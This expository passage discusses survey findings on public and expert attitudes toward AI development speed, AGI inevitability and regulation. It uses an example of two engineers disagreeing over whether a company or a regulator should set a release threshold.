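The UCL survey also found more optimism about AI than support for developing it quickly. While 54 per cent of respondents saw more benefits than risks, only 29 per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. At least about a quarter of respondents therefore saw more benefits than risks but did not support that pace. In the Pew Research Center survey, too, experts were far more excited about AI than the public was, but almost as worried about weak regulation.

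UCL respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to favour fast development, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Some may have thought that if AGI is coming anyway, careful people should build it first, which resembles Amodei's argument about authoritarian states. Others may have wanted a slowdown. Believing that AGI is inevitable can therefore increase both hopes and fears without determining which policy someone prefers.

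Practitioners who weigh AI's benefits and ethical concerns in the same way may still disagree about who should make the rules. Two engineers might both refuse to release the hiring tool until it passed a 90 per cent test, but one might want the company to set that threshold and the other a regulator. Their choice would depend on whom they trusted not to lower the threshold when a product scored 85.
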